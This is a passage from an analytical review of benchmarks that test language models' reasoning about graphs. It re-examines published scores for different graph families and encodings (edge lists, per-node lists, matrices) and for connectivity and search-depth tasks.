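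| Edge count | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| Neighbours | 13.1 | 12.8 |
| Cycle | 58.0 | 61.2 |

The two sets of scores are nearly the same, which supports Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion that examples mainly explain the task and need not come from the same graph family as the question. Averaged over all seven families, examples raised the degree score from 17.6% to 29.6% and the node-count score from 23.0% to 31.7%. They made almost no difference to edge counts and neighbour lists, and lowered the scores on both yes/no tasks.

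### Listing the nodes that are not neighbours

PaLM did worst at listing the nodes that were *not* neighbours of a given node. It scored 0.5% without examples and close to zero with every other prompt. On ER graphs, it listed neighbours correctly 14.7% of the time without examples.

Answer length does not explain this gap. When *p* is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, a node in an ER graph is equally likely to have any number of neighbours from 0 to *n* − 1. The number of non-neighbours has the same distribution, so lists of neighbours and non-neighbours are equally long on average. Replying "none" every time would score about 9%, assuming the test includes nodes joined to all the others.

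Fatemi and colleagues point out that the prompt lists only the edges that exist. They conclude that language models "lack a global model of a graph". A more modest explanation is that the task takes an extra step. A model can copy a node's neighbours from the prompt, but to find the non-neighbours it must find all the neighbours and then remove them from the list of nodes. A mistake in either step makes the answer wrong. The score is too low to show which explanation is right, and it comes from one 2023 model.

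### Chains and cliques in NLGraph

Wang and colleagues, who built NLGraph, suspected that models were answering connectivity questions by counting how often the two nodes appear in the prompt, without looking for a path. This shortcut could work well because a node with many edges appears often and is also more likely to be connected to other nodes.

To test this, they made two sets of 120 questions on which counting would give the wrong answer. In the chain set, each graph consists of several separate paths, and the question is about the two ends of one of them. Each end appears in only one edge, but the two are connected. In the clique set, each graph consists of several dense pieces, and the question is about two nodes in different pieces. Both nodes appear often, but no path connects them. The scores of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 were as follows, with the average of the two sets added:

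| Prompt | General questions | Chain | Clique | Average of chain and clique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 74.67 | 51.67 | 60.83 | 56.3 |
| Examples | 83.33 | 45.00 | 73.33 | 59.2 |
| Examples with steps | 85.33 | 40.83 | 85.00 | 62.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 66.00 | 92.50 | 52.50 | 72.5 |
| Examples with steps, most common of five answers | 82.67 | 44.17 | 83.33 | 63.8 |

Wang and colleagues write that performance dropped by more than 40% "across various settings". In percentage points, only one drop was that large, from 85.33% to 40.83% on chains when the prompt included examples with steps. The share of questions whose right answer is "yes" also changed, from half in the general set to all in the chain set and none in the clique set. Averaging the chain and clique scores restores the balance, and the drop is 18 to 24 points under four of the five prompts. Under the fifth,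 the score rose by 6.5 points, which could be chance with so few questions.

The new questions were harder under most prompts, but counting mentions is probably not the reason. A model that relied on counting would answer "connected" more often for the clique pairs than for the ends of chains, but the opposite happened under all five prompts. With examples and steps, for instance, the model answered "connected" for 41% of the chain pairs and 15% of the clique pairs.

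A shallow search fits these results better. Looking one or two steps ahead is enough for most of NLGraph's general questions. A model that does this and answers "no" when it finds no path will be right about the cliques and wrong about long chains. The three prompts with examples produced roughly this pattern. The prompt "Let's think step by step" made the model answer "connected" much more often, including for almost half of the clique pairs, which explains part of that prompt's 92.50% score on chains.

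### GraphOmni: families, encodings and prompts together

GraphQA and NLGraph tested models that are now old. GraphOmni, a 2025 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, covers twelve later models, from Llama 3 8B to OpenAI's o4-mini. Its graphs come from seven families: two kinds of ER graph, bipartite versions of both (two groups of nodes, with edges only between the groups), BA graphs, BA forests and scale-free graphs. It has no SBM graphs. The six tasks are connectivity, cycle detection, shortest path, breadth-first order, diameter (the greatest distance between any two nodes) and counting triangles (sets of three nodes that are all neighbours).

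Xu and colleagues combined every graph with seven encodings and nine prompts, producing 241,726 questions. This makes it possible to compare how much each choice affects the score. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest average scores for the open models, on hard questions with 20 to 30 nodes.

| Task | Between families | Between encodings | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
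| Connectivity | 21.6 | 12.7 | 20.8 |
| Shortest path | 16.2 | 29.8 | 19.6 |
| Breadth-first order | 14.0 | 13.5 | 4.0 |
| Cycle | 8.9 | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| Diameter | 4.4 | 6.3 | 16.3 |
| Triangles | 3.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The graph family affects the score about as much as the encoding or the prompt does, and which of the three matters most depends on the task. For shortest paths, the open models averaged 48.5% when the encoding listed each node with its neighbours and 18.7% when it gave the graph as a grid of zeros and ones. For the diameter, the prompt made the biggest difference. No encoding or prompt was best for every task.

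The gaps between families are hard to interpret because the graphs also differ in size and density. Here are the scores on hard shortest-path questions, with the families in order of their average number of edges:

| Family | Average nodes | Average edges | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA forest | 25.6 | 21.7 | 55.6 |
| Scale-free | 25.5 | 35.2 | 48.9 |
| BA | 25.3 | 88.3 | 46.2 |
| Bipartite ER, random *p* | 25.6 | 89.0 | 39.7 |
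| Bipartite ER, fixed number of edges | 25.5 | 94.7 | 42.5 |
| ER, random *p* | 25.3 | 165.5 | 43.4 |
| ER, fixed number of edges | 26.0 | 179.2 | 39.5 |

Scores mostly fall as the number of edges rises. Xu and colleagues suggest that forests do well because tree-like paths suit the way models reason. But forests also have the shortest edge lists, and they never have more than one path between two nodes, so a model that finds any path has found the shortest. The BA graphs and the first bipartite family have almost the same numbers of nodes and edges, which makes them fairer to compare, and the BA score is 6.5 points higher. This may be because hubs shorten the paths in a BA graph, while two nodes on the same side of a bipartite graph are always at least two steps apart.

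Forests also had the highest score on hard breadth-first questions, 27.6%, compared with 4.0% for ER graphs with a fixed number of edges. These forests averaged 27.9 nodes and 20.1 edges, which means about eight separate trees. A search that starts in one tree never leaves it, so the correct answer usually lists only some of the nodes. Forests had the lowest score on connectivity questions, 65.9%, compared with 81% to 85% for the other families. "No" must be the right answer more often when the graph is in several pieces, which lowers the score of any model that tends to answer "yes".

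The small number of graphs adds uncertainty. Each question appears in 63 versions, one for every combination of encoding and prompt, so the 65,452 hard questions come from only about 1,040 different ones, or roughly 31 for each task and family. The confidence intervals that Xu and colleagues report reflect variation across models, encodings and prompts, and are little help in predicting how scores would change with a new sample of graphs. On hard breadth-first questions, models scored 13.8% on one bipartite family and 6.7% on the other, although the two families differ only in how the generator sets the number of edges and their graphs had nearly the same average size. Gaps of a few points between families could easily be due to chance.

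The averages by family also seem to leave out the strongest model. They match the mean of nine of the twelve models, excluding o4-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-8B.

### Real graphs

GraphOmni's check on real graphs shows that the source of the graphs can matter a great deal even for a strong model such as o4-mini. On hard questions, o4-mini counted triangles correctly in 17.5% of the synthetic graphs and 65.3% of the real ones. Half of the real graphs were molecules, which rarely contain rings of three atoms, so the right answer was probably often zero. o4-mini's diameter score also rose, from 34.6% on synthetic graphs to 64.1% on real ones.

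The results on the two yes/no tasks, connectivity and cycle detection, are more puzzling. "Yes" was nearly always the right answer on both. Connectivity scores were higher than on synthetic graphs in 17 of 18 comparisons (six models at three levels of difficulty). Cycle detection scores were lower in 14 of the 18, according to Xu and colleagues' figures, although they write that these scores also improved across the board. Having mostly "yes" answers raises a model's score only if the model tends to answer "yes", and Mistral 7B, which scored about 50% on cycle detection, apparently failed to report a cycle in half of the graphs.

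### Large graphs seen through random walks

Listing every edge in a prompt is impractical for very large graphs. In *Evaluating LLMs on Large-Scale Graph Property Estimation via Random Walks*, Maurya and Liu (2026) instead gave models only statistics from random walks, which move repeatedly from a node to one of its neighbours. Their benchmark, EstGraph, includes synthetic graphs of up to 100,000 nodes from three families: Barabási–Albert, Erdős–Rényi and a partitioned family whose nodes form clusters, much as in a stochastic block model.

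One task is to estimate the number of nodes. The standard method comes from counting wild animals. If two independent samples of 1,000 nodes have 20 nodes in common, the second sample contains 2% of the first, so the graph has about 50,000 nodes. The method assumes that every node is equally likely to be in a sample, but a simple random walk visits nodes with many neighbours more often. A Metropolis–Hastings walk corrects for this by sometimes staying where it is instead of moving to a node with more neighbours.

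The table gives the median error, as a percentage of the true number of nodes, for graphs of 10,000 to 100,000 nodes. The models received statistics from Metropolis–Hastings walks.

| Method | BA | ER | Partitioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.1 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0 | 12.1 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.8 | 36.8 | 17.5 |
| Standard formula, same type of walk | 12.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
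| Standard formula, uniform sample of nodes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Three of the four models made clearly larger errors on BA graphs than on ER graphs, but so did the standard formula when it used the same type of walk. o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did only slightly worse than the formula. With a uniform sample of nodes, the formula was accurate to within 1% on all three families. The larger errors on BA graphs therefore come mostly from the sampling, because a walk has trouble evenly sampling a graph with large hubs. With simple random walks, which favour hubs, the errors on BA graphs rose to between 25% and 53%.

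In another EstGraph task, the models had to name the family from the degrees of the nodes that a walk had visited. The choices were BA, ER, a grid, and LFR, a type of graph with communities in which some nodes also have far more neighbours than most. All four models recognized every grid. On the other three families, their preferences for certain answers affected the scores:

| Model | BA | ER | LFR |
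|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 identified every BA graph correctly, but it is unlikely to have recognized them, since it misidentified nearly all the ER and LFR graphs. Maurya and Liu report that o3 tended to choose BA over LFR, while Gemini tended to choose LFR over BA. These two families are hard to tell apart by degrees alone. Maurya and Liu rank o3 first overall, but its average across all four families is 78.3%, the same as DeepSeek-V3.1's.

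### What a fair comparison would hold equal

To isolate the effect of a graph's shape, a tester would have to keep at least four other things equal across families.

The first thing to control when comparing kinds of graph is the base rate, the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". GraphQA's cycle scores show how an uncontrolled base rate can distort the comparison. NLGraph's chain and clique sets are balanced between "yes" and "no" only when averaged together. GraphOmni balances its cycle questions overall, but not its connectivity questions. Reporting accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" questions would also reveal the problem, without further testing.

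The number of edges should also match across graph families. In GraphQA, only stars and paths match, and in GraphOmni's hard shortest-path questions, the family averages differ by a factor of eight. With the same encoding, prompt length depends mostly on the number of edges. EstGraph mostly avoids this problem because its prompts contain summary statistics instead of an edge list.

Finally, the questions should require equally deep searches. NLGraph's chain questions involve much longer paths than its general ones, so they test depth and shape at the same time. None of the four studies controls for all of these factors, and the newest models they test date from 2025.

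A fairer test would compare graphs with the same number of edges. A BA graph with 20 nodes and *m* = 3 has 51 edges, so a tester can generate ER graphs with exactly 51 and keep only the SBM graphs that have 51. The usual connectivity question would not work, because a path joins every pair of nodes in a BA graph. The tester could instead ask whether two nodes are two or three steps apart, and choose equal numbers of pairs at each distance in every family.

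Such a test would measure something narrower than the existing tests do. BA graphs have short paths because they have hubs, so matching the distances removes part of what makes them different. Someone testing how well a model handles typical hub-heavy networks should keep those differences and report the base rate and number of edges with the score.

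## How much does the score depend on how the graph is written down?

Testers can write the same graph down in many ways, and the choice can change a model's score by tens of percentage points. Models trained on a single format are especially sensitive to this choice. Strong reasoning models' scores drop less on average, but they can still drop a lot on particular tasks.

### One graph in four encodings

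Take the six-node graph from the first section, with edges 0-1, 0-2, 1-2, 2-3 and 4-5. An edge list has one line for each edge:

```
(0, 1)
(0, 2)
(1, 2)
(2, 3)
(4, 5)
```

A per-node list, which programmers call an adjacency list, has one line for each node and gives its neighbours:

```
0: 1, 2
1: 0, 2
2: 0, 1, 3
3: 2
4: 5
5: 4
```

An adjacency matrix has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge:

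```
   0 1 2 3 4 5
0  0 1 1 0 0 0
1  1 0 1 0 0 0
2  1 1 0 1 0 0
3  0 0 1 0 0 0
4  0 0 0 0 0 1
5  0 0 0 0 1 0
```

A friendship story replaces the numbers with people:

> Ann and Ben are friends. Ann and Cara are friends. Ben and Cara are friends. Cara and Dan are friends. Eve and Finn are friends.

A reader has to go through a different amount of text in each case to find the neighbours of node 2 (or Cara). The last column gives that amount for a 20-node graph with 57 edges.

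| Encoding | Lines in total | Lines to read for one node | Lines to read, 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 5 | 5 | 57 |
| Per-node list | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Matrix | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Friendship story | 5 | 5 | 57 |

The matrix is harder to use than it looks in the table. Its row for node 2 is 1 1 0 1 0 0, and the reader has to work out that the 1s are in columns 0, 1 and 3. With 20 nodes, the reader has to keep track of positions in a row of 20 digits. Counting edges is easiest with an edge list, where the answer is the number of lines. The per-node list and the matrix both contain every edge twice, so the reader has to count ten entries and halve the result.

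These counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, because a language model doesn't read line by line as a person does, but they predict several of the results below.

### GraphQA's nine encodings

In 2023, Fatemi and colleagues tested PaLM 62B on ER graphs with nine encodings and five prompts. Two encodings number the nodes. One is an edge list, confusingly named "adjacency" in GraphQA, and the other, named "incident", lists each node's neighbors. The other seven use names or letters, as in a friendship story or a list of co-authors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tasks with three of the prompts.

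| Task | Encoding | No examples | Examples | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Edge list | 19.8 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| | Per-node list | 53.8 | 36.6 | 30.2 |
| | Other seven | 4.0–16.4 | 3.4–11.8 | 7.2–14.4 |
| Node degree | Edge list | 12.4 | 15.4 | 71.2 |
| | Per-node list | 25.0 | 33.6 | 75.0 |
| | Other seven | 9.0–16.0 | 12.2–18.0 | 14.6–17.8 |
| Node count | Edge list | 18.8 | 47.2 | 57.0 |
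| | Per-node list | 15.6 | 51.2 | 57.6 |
| | Other seven | 22.0–24.2 | 14.2–21.4 | 15.2–23.0 |

PaLM listed neighbours best from the per-node list under all five prompts. This is unsurprising, since the answer is already on one line and the model only has to copy it. Fatemi and colleagues give a similar explanation, that this encoding puts the relevant facts close together.

They also conclude that numbering the nodes helps when the answer is a number. For counting nodes, this was true only when the prompt included solved examples. Without examples, the two numbered encodings had the lowest scores of the nine. The examples may have taught PaLM that when labels start at 0, the number of nodes is one more than the last label, a shortcut that doesn't work when the labels are names.

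The degree scores show how an average over encodings can mislead. With worked steps, PaLM averaged 29.2%, but it scored above 70% on two encodings and below 18% on the other seven.

According to the abstract of the GraphQA paper, the right encoding can improve performance by 4.8% to 61.8%, depending on the task. Each figure is the percentage-point gap between the best and worst of the nine encodings for one task and one prompt. The largest gap comes from the degree task, with a prompt that included worked steps and an instruction to construct the graph first. PaLM scored 75.2% with the per-node list and 13.4% with a social network of named people. Switching to the per-node list from a plain edge list, which scored 66.8%, would have gained only 8.4 points. Without examples, the gap on the same task was 16 points, so the gap depends on the prompt as well as the task.

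The smallest gap between the best and worst encodings, 4.8 points, is on edge counting and may be mostly chance. The scores are all multiples of 0.2%, so each is probably based on 500 questions. With that many questions and an accuracy of about 12%, the best and worst of nine equally good encodings would typically differ by around 4 points by chance alone.

On the two yes/no tasks, the encoding may only have changed how often PaLM answered yes. Without examples in the prompt, its scores ranged from 39.6% to 49.0% when asked whether an edge exists, and from 68.8% to 82.0% when asked whether the graph contains a cycle. No encoding clearly beat always giving the same answer.

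### Rewording the question

Fatemi and colleagues also kept the friendship story fixed and changed only the question. One version used graph terms, such as "What is the degree of node i?", and the other used everyday terms, asking how many friends a person has. They tested PaLM 62B and a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XXS, on five tasks with two prompts.

The models scored higher with the everyday wording in 16 of the 20 comparisons, but only by about 2 points on average. The largest gain was on whether an edge exists, where the small model rose from 42.8% to 60.8% without examples. The larger model, given worked examples, fell from 46.6% to 38.6% on the same task. Since this is a yes/no question, both changes could come from a shift in how often each model answers "yes".

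Another variation of the story described the edges with a random mix of relations, such as colleagues, siblings and roommates, instead of calling everyone friends. Most of the small model's scores barely changed, but with no examples in the prompt, its score on the cycle task rose from 65.2% to 84.4%, close to what it would have got by always answering "yes".

### Separating labels, structure and syntax

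GraphQA's encodings differ in several ways at once. The friendship story, for instance, changes both the node names and the wording of each edge. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Serialization*, divide an encoding into three parts that a tester can vary separately:

- the node labels, meaning which node is number 1, which is number 2 and so on
- the data structure (edge list, per-node list or matrix) and the order of its entries
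- the syntax, such as plain text, the data format JSON or program code

Changing the labels shouldn't make a question harder, because the steps to answer it stay the same. Changing the structure or order can make it harder, because the model may have to search more text to find a node's neighbours. The syntax shouldn't matter to an ideal reader, but a model may have seen one format more than others in training.

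Herbst and colleagues used 49 of the 50 tasks in the Erdős data set, with 100 graphs for each. They tested six models: two small Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion, and two G1 models, which Guo and colleagues had made by training Qwen models further on Erdős. The study includes more than 1.5 million runs. With the original format, Qwen-7B averaged 34%, G1-7B 69% and gpt-oss-120B 88%.

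### When the labels give away the answer

To test the effect of labels, Herbst and colleagues randomly renumbered the nodes of every graph ten times and re-sorted the edges each time. The G1 models lost more accuracy than the Qwen models they came from.

Bipartite matching, the task of pairing off nodes across two groups, shows one reason. In Erdős, the first group is always nodes 1 to *x* and the second group is the rest, such as {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8, 9} in a graph with nine nodes. A model that has learned this pattern only has to find where the first group ends. Accuracy on the task dropped after renumbering, which can produce groups such as {2, 5, 6, 9} and {1, 3, 4, 7, 8} that the model has to work out by following edges.

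Further training did make the models' numerical answers more consistent, in that the G1 models' replies varied less across the ten numberings than the Qwen models' did. Herbst and colleagues attribute this mainly to higher accuracy, since two correct answers to the same question always agree. On some of the hardest tasks, however, the replies became more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

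### The order of the edges

Shuffling the edge list can lower the score as much as changing the labels. On bipartite matching, G1-7B scored 85% with a sorted edge list and 8% with a shuffled one, although every node kept its number. In a sorted list, the smaller number comes first in each pair, so the first node always belongs to the first group. The shuffle also appears to have swapped the two ends of some edges, which would have removed this clue.

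Even gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model with no special training on Erdős, fell from 94% to about 70%. With a shuffled per-node list, gpt-oss-120B still scored 93%, but G1-7B again scored only 8%, down from 70% with a sorted list.

Herbst and colleagues found that, across all tasks, shuffling lowered scores more with edge lists than with per-node lists. Their explanation is that a sorted edge list keeps most of a node's edges together, while a shuffled one scatters them. A per-node list keeps each node's neighbours on one line even when the lines are shuffled. Qwen-7B's scores for listing neighbours fit this explanation: 72% with a sorted edge list, 52% with a shuffled one and 88% with a per-node list.

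Herbst and colleagues also describe an earlier study of edge order by Ge and colleagues (2025), which covered five tasks. Models did better when the edges were listed in the order of a search through the graph than when they were in random order. Breadth-first order worked better for more local tasks. Depth-first order, which follows one path as far as it goes before turning back, was more competitive on tasks that involve the whole graph.

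### Structure and syntax

The best data structure depends on the task. G1-7B counted edges correctly in 97% of graphs with the original edge list, 25% with a per-node list and 10% with a matrix. Herbst and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions contain distracting text, but another of their tests points to a simpler reason for the drop to 25%. When they listed every edge in both directions, and said so in the prompt, G1-7B's score fell to about 17%. The model had probably learned to count entries, which gives twice the right number when each edge appears twice. gpt-oss-120B's score fell much less after the same change, from 91% to 86% with sorted lists.

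Herbst and colleagues rewrote the edge list as JSON, as NetworkX code and as code for PyG, another Python library. The change in syntax affected the largest model, gpt-oss-120B, least. It averaged 88% with every format except PyG. G1-7B did best with the original Erdős format on 28 of the 49 tasks, while Qwen-7B did best with JSON on 24.

PyG was usually the worst format, but it changes more than syntax. It lists the first ends of all the edges in one row and the second ends in another. Written this way, even with each edge only once, the six-node graph becomes

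```
0 0 1 2 4
1 2 2 3 5
```

To find the other end of the fourth edge, the model has to count to the fourth entry in the second row. PyG also lists each edge in both directions, which makes the rows twice as long. Across the four formats, the G1 models' scores varied almost twice as much as the Qwen models', and Herbst and colleagues attribute most of this to PyG.

### Do reasoning models still depend on the format?

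Two benchmarks from 2026 appear to disagree about whether the input format affects performance. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from GraphOmni's, report in *GTA* that the format still affects even the strongest models they tested. Zhang and colleagues conclude from GrAlgoBench that performance is "largely independent of input format".

GT Bench, the benchmark in the first study, has 24 problems. Twenty come in sparse and dense versions and four use trees, for a total of 44 settings. Every question is written in four formats: the per-node list, the matrix, ordinary prose, and "structured language", a template with keywords and indentation. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight models.

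| Model | Prose | Structured language | Matrix | Per-node list | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 27.4 | 29.4 | 28.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.2 | 33.4 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 7.3 |
| Phi-4 | 43.7 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.9 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 47.6 | 3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.1 | 63.1 | 62.1 | 71.3 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 1.9 |
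| o3-mini | 87.4 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 2.8 |

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly did better with the per-node list. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with the matrix, but that may be chance. Each model answered 10,000 questions, or about 2,500 per format if they were split evenly. With that many questions, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 1.6 points even if all four formats worked equally well.

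The gaps between formats can be larger on individual tasks than in these averages, because a format that helps with one task can hurt with another. Averaged over the models, accuracy at finding the largest clique in a dense graph (the largest set of nodes that are all neighbours) was 38.6% with the matrix and 22.1% with structured language. For finding the centre of a tree, accuracy was higher with structured language, at 60.8% compared with 42.6% for the matrix. The largest gap that Xu and colleagues mention is on connectivity in sparse graphs, where scores ranged from 60.5% to 89.1%. Some of that gap could reflect a change in how often the models answered "yes", since connectivity is a yes/no task.

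All three models in this test scored lower when given all four formats at once than when given any single format. GPT-4o scored 40.3% with all four. The prompt was three to four times as long, which may be part of the reason.

Choosing a suitable format for each question worked better. Xu and colleagues built a system, the Graph Theory Agent, that picks a format and then breaks the problem into steps, without changing the model itself. It raised Phi-4's score on the easier questions from 53.5% to 69.1%. They credit 7.0 points of the gain to breaking the problem into steps, which leaves about 8.6 points for the choice of format.

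The evidence from GrAlgoBench is much narrower. Zhang and colleagues compared formats with one model, Qwen3-32B, on two tasks and graphs of up to 50 nodes. One task was to count the nodes within *k* steps of a given node. The other was to find the weight of a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of edges that connects all the nodes. Three formats used real street names and the fourth was an edge list with numbered nodes. On graphs of 8 to 15 nodes, every format scored 100%, which leaves no room for a difference. On graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, the scores were as follows:

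| Task | Measure | Edge list | Per-node list | Table of edges | Numbered nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes within *k* steps | pass@k | 93.3 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| | cons@k | 66.7 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Minimum spanning tree | pass@k | 23.3 | 23.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| | cons@k | 13.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |

Judging by the percentages, each cell covers 30 questions. If so, the most common answer on the first task was right all 30 times with the per-node list and 20 times with the edge list. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. It also makes sense, because a search of several steps has to look up neighbours repeatedly, and the per-node list keeps each node's neighbours together.

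The spanning-tree results are less reliable. The model scored 23% with an edge list here, but 63% on pass@k in the main GrAlgoBench results, on graphs of the same size and apparently with the same kind of edge list. Something other than the format must have changed between the two tests.

The two studies therefore disagree much less than they first appear to. GrAlgoBench finds no effect where the questions are too easy to show one, and a large effect on at least one task with harder questions. The choice of formats explains less of the disagreement. GrAlgoBench leaves out the matrix and ordinary prose, but QwQ-32B would still show a gap of 8.2 points in GT Bench without them. The model matters too, since DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both from January 2025, had much smaller average gaps than QwQ-32B. Neither study tests the leading models of late 2026.

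### Names and numbers in brain graphs

In *Surface Cues Over Structure* (November 2026), Roy and Saifuddin tested whether models answer from what they remember about the nodes' names instead of from the edges. They used brain scans of 768 people, 280 of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and turned each scan into a graph whose nodes were 116 brain regions. They joined two regions with an edge if the correlation between their activity was among the strongest 10% of that person's positive correlations, which gave each graph 667 edges.

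Six models had to decide whether each person had ADHD. Four were fairly small: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-14B and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The other two were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

The first test compared prompts that left out the region names, listed them separately or wrote them into every edge. The second test replaced each raw correlation with a z-score, which shows how far the value lies above or below the average for that connection across the group.

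Always answering "no ADHD" would be right for 63.5% of the people, and no model did meaningfully better. A fairer measure averages a model's accuracy on people with ADHD and its accuracy on people without it, so guessing would score about 50%. All 36 combinations of model and format score between 46% and 53% on this measure.

Switching from raw correlations to z-scores made every model more likely to answer "ADHD", while making the names more prominent had no consistent effect. Without names, the switch to z-scores raised the share of people with ADHD whom Llama identified from 19% to 93%, but its accuracy on people without ADHD fell from 83% to 5%. As the names became more prominent, the share of people with ADHD whom Qwen3 identified rose from 44% to 80%, then fell to 56%.

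The third test was about the graph itself. The models had to name the 20 regions with the most edges, and Roy and Saifuddin counted a reply as correct if it overlapped with the true list by at least 60%. The models also had to name the ten pairs of brain networks (groups of regions that work together) with the most edges between or within them.

| Model | Best-connected regions (% correct) | Network pairs (% correct) |
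|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 77.2 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.9 | 54.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 11.7 |

This is the strongest evidence in the study that a model can use the edges. But some regions may be well connected in most people, and Roy and Saifuddin don't report what a fixed list of those regions would have scored.

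In the fourth test, the researchers gave the models a list of each person's 20 best-connected brain regions and replaced 5 or 10 of them with less connected ones. The replacements either focused on brain networks linked to ADHD or were random. Qwen3 changed its answer for up to 74% of people, and Qwen2.5 for up to 14%. The two kinds of replacement had significantly different effects in only 5 of 36 comparisons, and about two would be expected by chance.

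For the fifth test, Roy and Saifuddin checked the explanations that three models gave for ten people each. Two people had the same count, a single edge within the network that directs attention. DeepSeek-V4-Flash described this as part of a healthy profile for one and as typical of ADHD for the other. GPT-5.6-Luna answered "ADHD" for all ten people, and Llama "no ADHD" for all ten.

Roy and Saifuddin conclude that reliance on surface cues explains the predictions better than use of the person's connections does. The results show that superficial changes alter the answers, but they give little support to the narrower claim that models answer from the region names, since adding the names had no consistent effect. The task may also be too hard to show whether models use the connections. The study doesn't report how well a classifier trained on the same graphs would do, so it is unclear how much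 these edges reveal about ADHD.

A more direct test would attach the names to the wrong regions and leave the edges alone. It would also work better with a question that a model can answer from the edges, such as which regions are best connected. GPT-5.6-Luna would be relying on the names if it kept giving those of regions that are usually well connected, and reading the graph if its answers followed the edges.

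## Are the early tests solved, and does accuracy survive deeper searches?

By 2025, reasoning models answered nearly all of NLGraph's hard connectivity questions correctly. But most of those questions take only a step or two of search, and accuracy still collapses when a model has to search much further. The depth at which this happens varies. Models from 2025 stayed accurate up to around 100 steps when given bare lists of edges, while some models from 2026 failed at fewer than 10 steps when they had to find the edges in a very long document.

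### What text-davinci-003 got right in 2023

The table gives the scores that Wang and colleagues reported for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, as the percentage of correct answers at each level of difficulty.

| Prompt | Connectivity: easy / medium / hard | Cycle: easy / medium / hard | Shortest path: easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 6.1 / 6.7 |
| No examples | 83.8 / 72.8 / 63.4 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 29.4 / 21.0 |
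| Examples | 93.8 / 83.8 / 76.6 | 80.0 / 70.0 / 61.0 | 31.1 / 26.0 |
| Examples with steps | 94.3 / 82.2 / 77.2 | 84.7 / 63.3 / 53.3 | 63.9 / 29.5 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 79.6 / 65.8 / 68.5 | 55.3 / 57.7 / 49.0 | 8.9 / 7.5 |
| Examples with steps, most common of five answers | 93.2 / 84.5 / 82.8 | 82.0 / 63.7 / 53.5 | 68.9 / 29.0 |

Examples with intermediate steps doubled the score on easy shortest-path questions, compared with examples that gave only the answers. They added only 3.5 points on hard shortest-path questions, and they lowered the score on hard cycle questions from 61.0% to 53.3%, barely above the score for always giving the same answer.

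The 8.9% score for the "Let's think step by step" prompt on easy shortest-path problems is probably an artefact of the scoring. With partial credit, the same replies scored 62.4%, more than the 46.0% for the prompt without examples. A path that isn't the shortest earns at most half a point, so at least about a quarter of the replies must have contained a shortest path. The task also asked for the path's total length, and replies that left it out or got it wrong presumably failed exact match.

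Finding a Hamilton path was much harder. With worked steps in the examples, the model succeeded on 40% of easy graphs and 8% of hard ones, and it did better with no examples. On Hamilton path and bipartite matching, adding examples lowered accuracy by 1 to 10.5 points. On topological sort and maximum flow, the model also did worse with worked steps in the examples than with plain examples.

Wang and colleagues conclude that elaborate prompts help less as problems get more complex. Their results for simulating a graph neural network don't fully fit that conclusion, since worked steps raised the score from 0% to 31%. They also tried two hints, one telling the model to construct the graph first and the other describing a suitable algorithm. These raised the score on hard cycle questions from 53.3% to 62.0% and 64.0%, respectively, but didn't help with Hamilton paths.

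Accuracy on the shortest-path task fell steadily as the number of nodes on the correct path increased, a result that anticipated the later work on depth.

### The 2025 rerun

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the hard connectivity questions. Text-davinci-003 had scored between 63% and 83%, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o scored 75% and DeepSeek-V3 79%, while the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 96% and 99%.

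The 2023 and 2025 scores measure somewhat different things. In 2023 the model only had to say whether a path existed, and half the time the right answer was "no". In 2025 a path always existed, and the model also had to write out a valid one. The newer test is stricter because a lucky "yes" scores nothing, but the model never has to show that no path exists, which takes a complete search of one connected part of the graph. GPT-4o's 75% therefore doesn't mean that it was worse at the task than text-davinci-003, which scored 83%.

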